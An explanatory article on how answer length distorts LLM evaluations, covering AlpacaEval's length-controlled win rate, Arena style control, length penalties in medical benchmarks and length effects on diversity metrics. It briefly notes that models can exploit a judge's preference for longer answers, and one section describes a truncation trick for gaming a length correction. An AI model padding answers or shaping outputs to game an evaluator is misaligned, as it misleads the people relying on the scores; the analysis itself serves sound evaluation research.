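Both judges and people favor longer answers to some degree, so benchmark designers often correct the scores after judging. They estimate how much a score rises with length and remove that part. The arithmetic is simple, but the estimate is difficult because it depends on whose answers are used to make it.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

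AlpacaEval's designers did not adjust for length at first, because the people in their data, like the judge, favored longer answers. After developers began to compete on the leaderboard, Dubois and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models could exploit the judge's preference for length in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

Their correction is a logistic regression. For an instruction $x$, it predicts the probability that the judge prefers the answer of model $m$ to that of the baseline $b$:

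$$q=\operatorname{logistic}\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\Delta}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right),\qquad \operatorname{logistic}(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The sum in the large brackets is the log odds of a win, so zero means an even chance. The difference $\theta_m-\theta_b$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, $\Delta$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference over all the instructions, and $\phi$ is how strongly the judge responds to length. The tanh function is 0.76 at one standard deviation and 0.96 at two, and it never reaches 1, so each further paragraph has less effect. $\gamma_x$ measures how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and the $\psi$ terms allow that difficulty to affect models by different amounts.

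The length-controlled win rate comes from setting $\Delta$ to zero for every instruction, keeping everything else, and averaging the predictions.

Suppose a model's answer to one instruction is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the model term is −0.2, the length coefficient is 1 and the instruction term is zero. The length term adds 0.76, so the log odds are −0.2 + 0.76 = 0.56, a 64% chance of winning. Without the length term they are −0.2, or 45%. In the regression, the model's lead over the baseline therefore comes from the length term.

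Dubois and colleagues estimate the $\gamma$ values once, from all models together, and then fit the remaining terms separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores. The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate, so swapping the two models turns 30% into 70%.

### What the correction did to the scores

Dubois and colleagues tested how easily a developer could change a model's benchmark score through prompting. They ran six models with the ordinary prompt, then with instructions to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible, and compared the scores.

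| Model | Raw: detailed | Raw: ordinary | Raw: concise | Adjusted: detailed | Adjusted: ordinary | Adjusted: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4 0613 | 23.2 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.8 | 9.2 | 7.4 | 22.0 | 19.3 | 15.8 |
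| Alpaca 7B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 4.5 |

The adjustment cut the range of GPT-4 Turbo's scores across the three prompts from 41 points to 10 and almost eliminated Mixtral's. The spread across prompts fell from about 25% of the average score to 10%, but most of the improvement was in those two models. Claude 2.1's range went from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly. Even after the adjustment, Claude 2.1 beats Mixtral under the ordinary prompt and loses to it under the concise one.

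Some of the remaining change in scores may be legitimate. A model that tries to be concise leaves out things a reader would have wanted, and a good correction should still let those omissions lower the score.

The adjustment also brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The rank correlation over 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for that increase is 0.07, so the evidence is suggestive but slightly short of the usual standard. The closer agreement suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had been rewarding length more than Arena's voters did. Those voters also favor long answers, so the agreement can't show that the adjustment removed all the effect of length.

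Models with short answers gained most from the adjustment. GPT-4 0613 averaged 1,140 characters, against 2,049 for the baseline, and its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, which moved it up 20 places. A Mistral model that Snorkel had tuned on preferences averaged 2,616 characters and fell eight places.

The table gives a rough check on that gain. The adjusted 30.2% is an estimate, not a measurement, of how GPT-4 0613 would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's. When the model did write detailed answers, its raw win rate was 23.2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo shows a similar gap (19.3% adjusted, 12.8% when detailed), while the two figures are about equal for Claude 2.1 and Mixtral. The detailed answers may still have been shorter than the baseline's, so the gap doesn't prove that the adjustment overstates GPT-4 0613's score.

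AlpacaEval now matters mainly for its method. It compares models with a November 2023 version of GPT-4 on fairly simple English instructions. A strong 2026 model would probably win most of these comparisons at any reasonable length, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart.

### Style control in Arena

Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength $\beta$ and sets the chance that A beats B to $\operatorname{logistic}(\beta_A-\beta_B)$. A lead of 0.4, for example, means a 60% chance of winning. A regression on all the votes finds the strengths that fit best.

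In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to that regression:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\operatorname{logistic}\left(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\gamma_2 z_2+\cdots\right),\qquad z_1\propto\frac{n_A-n_B}{n_A+n_B}.$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the lengths of the two answers in tokens, and the other $z$ terms compare the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Dividing by the combined length makes the gap relative. A gap of 20 tokens is 0.02 on this scale when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. AlpacaEval's regression treats the two gaps as equal. Arena also uses the same $\gamma$ values for every model, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each.

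Length had by far the largest coefficient, and formatting had only minor additional effects. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models whose high ranks had puzzled users, dropped below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts.

Li and colleagues warn that the analysis is observational. A worked explanation of a reasoning problem makes an answer both longer and better, and the regression can attribute the improvement to length. They hoped to run randomized trials to determine how much of the effect is due to style.

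The approach has lasted, with one exception. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the leaderboard for models with web search went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in chat. This implies that style control was the default for chat by then. In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to the regression for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. One adjusts for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage for models from the developer whose model wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

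### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard, built on comparisons that interrupt ordinary conversations in the company's chat application. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Those win rates reflect both the appeal of length and any tendency of better models to write more, so Scale AI also used Bradley-Terry with controls for differences in token count, Markdown formatting and loading time. The table shows how each control changed the ranks of seven of the 13 models. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that clearly beat it, so ties are common.

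| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Loading time only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the length control. The formatting control helped o3, whose API answers often had no Markdown.

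Loading time is an odd thing to control for, because users preferred answers that took longer to appear. Scale AI suspects, perhaps rightly, that users took the wait as a sign of careful thought. But a model that reasons before answering is slower and may also give better answers. If so, controlling for loading time removes part of the benefit of reasoning, and the drop from second to seventh for the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 is partly an artifact of the control.

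### Fixed penalties in medical benchmarks

Some benchmarks grade answers with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. A longer answer has more chances to satisfy the rubric. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional (2026), which uses real conversations with clinicians, therefore subtracts a fixed penalty, reportedly 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000.

LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a raw score of 62.4 for GPT-5.6 Terra, with answers averaging 3,618 characters. The penalty is 1,618 / 500 × 1.47, or 4.8 points, which leaves 57.6. That is consistent with Terra's second place in the site's table of adjusted scores, below GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5 and above a third model at 55.7. Comparing Terra's raw score with Sol's adjusted score would wrongly rank Terra above Sol. According to the site, OpenAI's figures also aren't comparable with the HealthBench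 scores in Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with new models), because the scoring differs.

The older HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations, also adjusts for length. LLM Reference's *HealthBench* page lists a GPT-5.6 model with a raw score of 55.6 and answers averaging 1,764 characters. No adjusted score in the table is below 55.8, so the model's adjusted score must be higher than its raw score, and short answers seem to earn a bonus. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still reports HealthBench results, which the company revised on September 22 after finding a misconfiguration.

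*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the best source of raw and adjusted scores for models from many developers. Its Med Evidence Bench includes 852 short clinical scenarios and 365 cases built on real laboratory reports, all in Chinese. A model's score is the share of available rubric points it earns, and an answer with a safety-critical error earns none.

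Zhao and colleagues estimated the effect of length by experiment, an approach they took partly from HealthBench Professional. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answer a third of the questions three times, asking in turn for a concise, an ordinary and a detailed interpretation. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900 and Qwen's from about 820 to 2,500, and both models' scores rose with length. The researchers fitted a line to the three averages for each model and type of question, then averaged the four slopes to get 5.75 points per 1,000 characters on a 100-point scale.

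The adjusted score of an answer with raw score $S$ and length $L$ is

$$S_{\text{adj}}=\max\bigl(0,\;S-\beta\,(L-L_0)\bigr),$$

where $\beta$ is the slope and $L_0$ the median length of all ten models' answers, 1,151 characters for the short scenarios and 1,730 for the laboratory cases. Answers with a safety-critical error stay at zero. A 2,151-character answer to a short scenario with a raw score of 50 ends up with 44.25.

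| Model | Mean characters | Raw score | Adjusted score | Rank, raw → adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | 1,261 | 52.6 | 53.1 | 1 → 1 |
| OpenEvidence | 1,695 | 40.2 | 38.5 | 2 → 3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 1,088 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 3 → 2 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 2,277 | 35.9 | 31.8 | 4 → 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 889 | 34.5 | 37.1 | 5 → 4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1,776 | 33.8 | 31.9 | 6 → 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,045 | 32.5 | 34.1 | 7 → 5 |
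| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April preview | 1,594 | 30.7 | 29.5 | 8 → 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, August release | 1,018 | 28.8 | 30.0 | 9 → 8 |
| Spark X2 | 1,400 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 10 → 10 |

To a developer comparing the two DeepSeek rows, the August release looks worse than the preview on raw scores. After the adjustment, it scores slightly higher than the preview because its answers are more than a third shorter.

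HealthBench Professional's penalty works out to 2.9 points per 1,000 characters, about half of Med Evidence Bench's. But Med Evidence Bench is in Chinese, and a Chinese character carries far more information than a Latin letter, so its penalty may well be smaller for the same amount of content.

### Slopes within models and between them

Med Evidence Bench's slope and AlpacaEval's length coefficient come from comparing a model's answers with other answers by the same model. Arena's length coefficient mostly does too. Arena's regression gives each model its own strength estimate, which absorbs the effect of the model's usual wordiness. The length coefficient is then estimated from how votes change when the length gap between the same two models is wider or narrower than usual.

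All of these benchmarks then apply the slope to differences between models, where it may be wrong. When a prompt asks for brevity, a model usually drops some content, and its score falls. A model that is brief because of its training may instead have learned to put the same content in fewer words. Raising its score based on the first model's losses would make up for content it never left out.

Across the ten models in the table, there is little sign of the slope that Zhao and colleagues found within two of them. The correlation between mean length and raw score is only 0.02, and the best-fitting line rises by 0.4 points per 1,000 characters. However, ten models are too few to measure such a slope well, and differences in ability could easily hide a real effect of length.

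The slope also varies from model to model. On the short scenarios it was 7.9 points per 1,000 characters for DeepSeek and 4.2 for Qwen. Zhao and colleagues therefore call their adjusted scores a sensitivity analysis and don't claim to have removed the influence of length. Some of the changes in rank hold across a wider range of slopes than others. Kimi-K3 would overtake OpenEvidence even if the true slope were only a fifth of the estimate, but Qwen3.8-Max's narrow lead over Doubao would disappear with the lowest of the four slopes.

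### A model that always writes more

AlpacaEval's regression has a different problem when a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's. Suppose the gap is always between 400 and 1,200 characters, with a standard deviation of 200. The standardized gap is then between 2 and 6, where tanh is between 0.96 and 1. The length term is almost constant, so the regression can hardly separate it from the model's general advantage, and very different combinations of the two fit the same judgments about equally well.

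| Model term | Length coefficient | Win rate at actual lengths | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.0 | 68–69% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 69% | 57% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 69% | 69% |

With 805 instructions, a win rate near 69% has a standard error of up to about 1.6 points, so the data are not enough to tell which of these rows is right. The estimate then depends on how the model is fitted. Dubois and colleagues slightly penalize large length coefficients, which pulls the estimate toward the bottom row, where the adjustment changes nothing. The correction can therefore be weakest for the wordiest models.

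Rerunning a model with a concise prompt avoids this, and so does using one coefficient for all models, since other models' answers supply the missing comparisons. But a shared coefficient again requires assuming that length has the same effect for every model.

### Padding and useful detail

A regression that uses only lengths and verdicts cannot separate the effect of padding from the effect of useful content. For example, suppose a model matches the baseline in length and quality on half of the prompts and wins 50% of those comparisons. On the other half, it adds a warning that the reader needs, so its answers are longer and win 70%. Its raw win rate is 60%. The regression fits these results exactly with a model term of zero and a positive length coefficient, so the adjusted win rate is 50% and the gain from the warnings is removed. The data would be identical if the extra text were empty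 phrases that happened to please the judge, and in that case 50% would be the right answer.

In rubric-based benchmarks, the length penalty probably removes more credit for substance than for padding. The grader in Med Evidence Bench decides separately whether an answer meets each criterion, so padding should earn little. Scores probably rose with length mainly because detailed answers met more of the physicians' criteria. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their slope combines the effects of the prompt on length and on content.

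There can still be good reason to subtract the points gained from length. Every extra paragraph takes up a busy clinician's time, and without a penalty a model could list every possible diagnosis and collect the points for the right one. But the penalty then accounts for the reader's time, and an experiment with verbose prompts can't show how large it should be. The experiment measures how many points a longer answer gains, not how much it burdens the reader.

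### Exploiting the correction

A correction that credits short answers also gives developers a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues tested one such method on their own benchmark. They kept the GPT-4 answers that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut all the others to a few characters. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Because the short answers lose and the full-length ones win, a regression without the penalty on the length coefficient attributes the losses to length and predicts a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. The penalty lowers that to 12.2%.

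They ran the same attack on two simpler corrections. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw rate by a function of the average difference in length. The length-balanced win rate averages two win rates, one for cases where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for cases where it is shorter.

| Score | Points gained by truncation | Spread over concise, ordinary and detailed prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
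|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

Length balancing fails badly, giving the cheating model about 44%, because the few long answers left after truncation, nearly all of them winners, can count for half of the score. On the length-controlled score, the attack would have been pointless in practice, because even without the penalty the model's 25.9% is below the 30.2% that the lowest-scoring of the four GPT-4 versions on the leaderboard got with its full answers.

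A milder form of the same effect can occur without cheating. If a model tends to answer briefly when it knows little, its short answers will lose more often, and the regression will attribute some of those losses to length.

Med Evidence Bench's formula also has a loophole, because it adds points to any answer shorter than the median. A blank reply to a laboratory case would score 0.0000575 × 1,730 ≈ 0.099, or 9.9 points out of 100, which is more than half of Spark X2's score for real answers to those cases. The grader might instead count the missing calculations as a safety-critical error and give zero. Capping the adjusted score at the raw score would close the loophole but also remove the bonus for concise models.

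## Can longer or shorter answers make a model look more diverse?

Length can distort a measure of variety in either direction. A measure that divides the number of different words by the total number of words tends to make a wordy model look repetitive, while one that counts different words or ideas tends to make it look inventive. Researchers use both kinds, so the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two models.

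### Why word ratios fall as answers get longer

The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8. Writers constantly reuse common words such as "the" and "of", so each new stretch of text adds fewer new words than the one before it. As an approximation, a text of $n$ words contains

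$$V(n)=K\,n^{\beta}$$

different words, where $K$ and $\beta$ describe the writer's habits and $\beta$ is less than 1. The type-token ratio is then $K\,n^{\beta-1}$. If $\beta$ is 0.6, doubling the length multiplies the ratio by $2^{-0.4}$, or 0.76, which is a drop of 24%. The table follows a writer whose 100-word answers contain 71 different words.

| Length in words | Different words | Type-token ratio |
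|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 108 | 0.54 |
| 400 | 164 | 0.41 |
| 800 | 248 | 0.31 |

The writer's vocabulary habits are the same in every row. In Lipphardt and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long on the website as through the API. By this calculation, the website answers would have a 24% lower type-token ratio even if the model chose its words in the same way.

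Many researchers join all of a model's answers into one long text before counting. Sampling twice as many answers then lowers the ratio too, so comparisons between models have to match both the number of answers and their length.

Distinct n-gram scores apply the same division to sequences of $n$ words. Pairs of words repeat less often than single words, and longer sequences less often still, so these scores fall more slowly as length grows. With exponents of 0.85 for pairs and 0.95 for triples, for example, doubling the length would cut the ratio by 10% for pairs and 3% for triples.

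The compression ratio rises with length for a related reason. gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, and later paragraphs have more earlier names and phrases to point to. In a file of joined answers, gzip looks back only about 32,000 characters. If the answers are short, many of them fit in that space, and the matches are mostly phrases that different answers share. If they are long, more of the matches come from within a single answer. A model can therefore get a higher compression ratio by returning to the same subject within each answer, even if its answers have no more in common with each other.

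### Six models summarizing the news

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) shows how large these effects are. The researchers had six instruction-tuned models, all from 2023 or earlier, summarize 500 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They scored the models' summaries, the journalists' summaries, the full articles and the first three sentences of each article. They then cut all the texts for each article to the length of the shortest and scored them again. A higher ratio means more repetition.

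| Text | Mean words | Compression ratio, full texts | Compression ratio, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole articles | 452 | 2.615 | 2.268 |
| First three sentences | 76 | 2.369 | 2.274 |
| Journalists' summaries | 52 | 2.277 | 2.189 |
| StableLM | 133 | 2.724 | 2.393 |
| Mistral | 115 | 2.499 | 2.320 |
| Llama-2 | 107 | 2.543 | 2.960 |
| StableBeluga | 91 | 2.452 | 2.288 |
| FlanT5 | 64 | 2.453 | 2.288 |
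| GPT-4 | 55 | 2.361 | 2.287 |

StableLM wrote the longest summaries and looked the least diverse on seven of the nine scores in the paper. (The text says all of them, but two scores that compare summaries in pairs put StableBeluga last.)

The articles give a cleaner test of length, because the same journalists wrote both the whole articles and their three-sentence openings. The whole articles score 2.615 and the openings 2.369. That gap is wider than the range across five of the six models (2.361 to 2.543). Some of the gap may have causes other than length, since the body of a news story is a different kind of writing from its opening, and text collected from web pages can include repeated layout.

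At equal length, the gap between articles and openings disappears, almost inevitably, because the two shortened texts contain nearly the same words. GPT-4 had looked clearly more varied than StableBeluga and FlanT5 because it wrote less, and at equal length the three are practically tied. The journalists' summaries are still the least repetitive, so their advantage over the models does not come from length alone.

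Llama-2's score instead rose from 2.543 to 2.960, and it replaced StableLM as the most repetitive model. This is probably because of a stock opening, such as an announcement that a summary follows. Such an opening is a small part of a full summary but can take up much of a truncated one. Scores on truncated answers therefore measure the variety of openings, which may differ from the variety of whole answers. Truncation also removes the ends of long answers, where a model that loops does most of its repeating.

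Length doesn't always decide the result. On a second news collection, XSum, FlanT5's summaries averaged 21 words, the same as the journalists', but had a compression ratio of 2.67, compared with 2.28 for the journalists'. FlanT5 was also the most repetitive model after truncation. The same paper compares stories that people wrote alone, with GPT-3 or with InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model. The three groups averaged nearly the same length (375, 372 and 370 words), so length doesn't explain why the stories written with InstructGPT were more repetitive, with a compression ratio of 3.06, compared with 2.94 for those written with GPT-3 and 2.90 for those written alone.

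In other cases, equalizing length reverses a ranking. Among five collections of instructions for training models, Dolly had the lowest compression ratio and Open Assistant the third lowest. When the texts were truncated, the two swapped places.

### Corrections that keep the whole text

The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) slides a window of fixed size, say 50 words, along the text, calculates the type-token ratio at each position and averages the results. HD-D calculates the ratio expected in a random sample of fixed size, usually 42 words, from the text. Both compare equal amounts of text without discarding any. The table also includes an n-gram score that is not corrected for length, which adds the ratios for sequences of one to four words. Higher values mean more variety on all three measures.

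| Text | N-gram score | MATTR | HD-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole articles | 2.637 | 0.837 | 0.896 |
| First three sentences | 3.041 | 0.856 | 0.892 |
| StableLM | 2.673 | 0.792 | 0.867 |
| GPT-4 | 3.124 | 0.853 | 0.891 |

The whole articles score 13% below their openings on the n-gram measure, 2% below on MATTR and slightly above on HD-D, so the corrections remove most or all of the effect of length. StableLM still comes last of the six models on both corrected measures, so it was the most repetitive on this collection, although its long summaries made it look more repetitive than it was.

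However, the length-corrected measures MATTR and HD-D do not show whether a model's answers differ from each other, because they measure the variety of vocabulary within a stretch of text. Suppose a model returns the same 300-word answer 50 times. Joining the copies barely changes the average ratio within a 50-word window, and the relative frequencies of the words stay exactly the same. Both measures would therefore give the 50 identical answers almost the same score as a single answer.

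Self-BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences each answer shares with the others, may be a diversity measure that length affects less. Its correlation with length was low in the news summaries, but most of its values there were 0.002 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, which left little variation for length to explain.

Another correction, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), does much less than its name suggests. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* used it on 16 answers per prompt. If the answers contain $T$ n-grams, $U$ of them different, and the tokenizer has a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, then

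$$\mathrm{EAD}=\frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{V}\right)^{T}\right]}.$$

EAD divides by the number of different tokens expected from $T$ random draws if every token were equally likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 2,000 draws would give about 1,980 different ones, so this is almost the same as dividing by 2,000. For single words with the exponent of 0.6, doubling the text from 2,000 to 4,000 words lowers the uncorrected ratio by 24.2% and EAD by 23.5%. The correction fails because writers reuse common words from the first sentence on, while random draws from a large vocabulary rarely repeat.

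This affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that further training reduces variety of meaning but not of wording. On story prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 for the base model, which had only general training, to 0.80 for the final reasoning model. The experiment allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. If some of the base model's stories ran on or looped, that would have lowered its EAD, and part of the rise would come from answers ending properly. We can't tell how large that part is from the paper's average lengths.

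Even a comparison at equal length depends on the length chosen. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, compared people's continuations of a text with those of six GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 models. They kept only continuations of 466 to 489 words, and the models' texts compressed further than the human ones. They also measured how compressible each text was after every sentence. Beyond about 20 sentences, human writing stopped becoming more compressible, but the models' writing kept becoming more so.

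Comparing short excerpts would therefore understate the difference between people and these models. One correction curve also cannot suit both, because their repetition grows differently with length. Two of the six models were Llama models without instruction tuning, which may get stuck repeating text more often, so the pattern could be weaker in ordinary assistants.

### The same models, ranked in opposite orders

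Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, found that response length distorted two measures of diversity in opposite directions. They took essays by six models from a 2024 collection and gave the same prompts to six mostly newer models, with up to 1,000 essays per model on each of four topics: climate, global warming, maths anxiety and health misinformation. GPT-3.5's short essays had the highest type-token ratio, at about 0.5 to 0.6. The older models, which wrote less, also had the smallest vocabularies, measured as the number of different dictionary words across a model's essays. The newer models wrote more and had lower type-token ratios but larger vocabularies. Rudnicka and Juzek conclude that both rankings largely reflect length.

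A rough calculation shows how much length alone can change measures of diversity. On health misinformation, GPT-3.5 wrote about 299,000 words and GPT-5.4 Mini about 1,260,000, or 4.2 times as many, in a similar number of essays. If the number of different words in an essay grows as its length to the power of 0.6, that difference would multiply the number of different words by 2.4 but lower the type-token ratio by 44%, for example from 0.55 to 0.31. The true gap in length is somewhat larger, because about 16% of GPT-5.4 Mini's essays on this topic reached the generation cap of 2,048 tokens.

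Dividing by length works well for contractions such as "don't", which the same study also compared. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 30,612 per million words, GPT-5.4 Mini used 1,236 and GPT-3.5 used 120. A writer with steady habits uses about twice as many contractions in twice as much text, so a rate per million words removes the effect of length. But the number of different words grows more slowly than the text, so dividing it by the total number of words removes only part of that effect.

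### Do longer answers look more alike in meaning?

Two answers can share few words and still express the same idea, so researchers also compare embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are barely related. A common diversity score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers.

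A simple model suggests why length should matter here too. Many embedding models average over the tokens of a text. Suppose each sentence contributes a part that represents the shared topic and an equally large random part of its own. Averaging $k$ sentences preserves the topic and shrinks the random part, so two texts of $k$ sentences have an expected similarity of about

$$\frac{1}{1+1/k}.$$

That is 0.50 for one sentence, 0.83 for five and 0.95 for twenty. The diversity score falls from 0.50 to 0.17 to 0.05, even though the sentences are just as varied. The effect is smaller in real answers. If every sentence in an answer develops the same unusual idea, averaging the sentences does not remove that idea.

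The news summaries offer some evidence that answer length can make a model look more diverse. One of the nine scores in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compares summaries using BERTScore, which matches each word in one text to the word with the most similar embedding in the other.

| | Average similarity | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail, full summaries | 0.689 | 0.667–0.702 |
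| CNN and Daily Mail, equal length | 0.672 | 0.670–0.674 |
| XSum, full summaries | 0.688 | 0.665–0.698 |
| XSum, equal length | 0.662 | 0.659–0.665 |

Truncating the summaries made them look less alike and removed nearly all of the differences between models. Before truncation, FlanT5 had by far the shortest summaries on XSum and also had the lowest similarity, which fits the idea that longer texts look more alike. But BERTScore also did not distinguish human summaries from model summaries, so it may be insensitive to the differences that remain at equal length.

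Embedding similarity is also an imperfect measure of whether two answers express the same idea. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a 2025 paper that treated a similarity of 0.8 as a sign that models were converging on the same ideas. They found that when two answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, their similarity was still above 0.8 in 20–32% of cases. A pair of answers with the same idea scored higher than a pair with different ideas only about 73% of the time. Shared topic, wording and length can all raise the similarity of answers that express different ideas.

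### A menu of metaphors

Counting ideas directly avoids the problems of embeddings but brings back the opposite distortion, because a longer answer has room for more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to "Write a metaphor about time", 50 times each. Claude Fable 5, which was not among the 15, recorded everything each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%.

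These shares add up to more than 100% because some answers contained several metaphors. The prompt asked for one, but 132 answers offered a list to choose from, usually with an introduction such as "here are a few metaphors, depending on the mood". Only five models did this. Gemini 3.1 Pro offered a list in 86% of its answers, and Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 82%. The five OpenAI models never did. Schaeffer and colleagues did not compare the lengths of the two kinds of answers, but a list is almost certainly longer than a single metaphor.

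To measure variety, they calculated the effective number of comparisons. If $p_i$ is the share of all recorded comparisons that belong to type $i$, the effective number is

$$N=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right).$$

Six equally common comparisons give 6, but if one of the six is far more common than the rest, the number is closer to 1. The published counts also allow a calculation that includes every answer but only the first metaphor from each menu.

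| | Every comparison | First comparison in each answer | Answers with a single metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons counted | 1,229 | 749 | 617 |
| Share that are rivers | 49% | 76% | 85% |
| Effective number | 6.23 | about 2.5 | 1.86 |

Excluding answers that list several metaphors cuts the effective number of metaphors from 6.23 to 1.86. Most of the apparent variety came from the later items in those lists, and 26 of the 37 different metaphors never appeared in an answer that gave only one.

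The middle column shows that 1.86 is slightly too low as a figure for all 15 models, because dropping the menus removes most of the answers from three of them. Those three may also have somewhat more varied first choices, since only 34% of the menus began with a river, compared with 85% of the single-metaphor answers.

A menu of options offers real variety, but only within a single answer. If one model returns the same list of six metaphors every time and another returns one of those six at random, both have an effective number of 6. A reader who wants options is better off with the first model. But a teacher whose class of thirty uses the first model will get thirty identical lists, while the second would give the students different metaphors. The effective number can distinguish the two models only if it counts just one metaphor per answer.

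A single wordy model can also distort the result for a large group. Schaeffer and colleagues applied the same method to 2,150 answers from 43 older open models, taken from the paper they were re-examining. One model, QwQ-32B-Preview, answered with long brainstorming lists, perhaps because it wrote its reasoning into the answer. Its 50 answers made up 2.3% of the total but contained 36.8% of all the comparisons, or about 26 comparisons per answer. The group's effective number was 7.11 with QwQ and 2.05 without it. A reader who saw only the higher figure might conclude that the 43 models were more varied than the 15 newer ones, even though almost all of the 43 wrote about rivers.

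### Evidence that length is not the whole explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether rewording the prompt could make answers more varied. They tried five rewordings on 12 topics, including love, travel and the Internet. All five raised the average embedding diversity of the pooled answers. The most effective one, which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, raised the score from 0.341 to 0.443, or 30%.

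The rewordings also changed the length of the answers. Median length ranged from 0.74 times the original with the poet instruction to 3.01 times with an instruction to draw on an unexpected domain. Across the 60 combinations of topic and rewording, those with longer answers tended to show smaller gains in diversity (rank correlation of −0.34 for the pooled answers and −0.43 within models). Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that length cannot explain the gains, because the instruction with the largest gain produced the shortest answers.

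That reasoning rules out only one kind of distortion. If longer answers look more alike, as the averaging model predicts, then shorter answers look more diverse, and part of the poet instruction's 30% gain may come from brevity. The unexpected-domain instruction is better evidence because its answers were three times as long as the originals and still more diverse, even though averaging would lower their score. Diversity rose both when answers became shorter and when they became longer, so length is unlikely to be the main cause.

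However, the gains may not reflect new ideas. When Claude Fable 5 sorted samples of the answers by their central idea, the effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0 with the poet instruction, a change that could easily be due to chance. Among answers that fitted an identifiable idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to 34%. But the share of answers that fitted none rose from 20% to about 40%, and the method could not distinguish rare new ideas from unusual wording in those answers.

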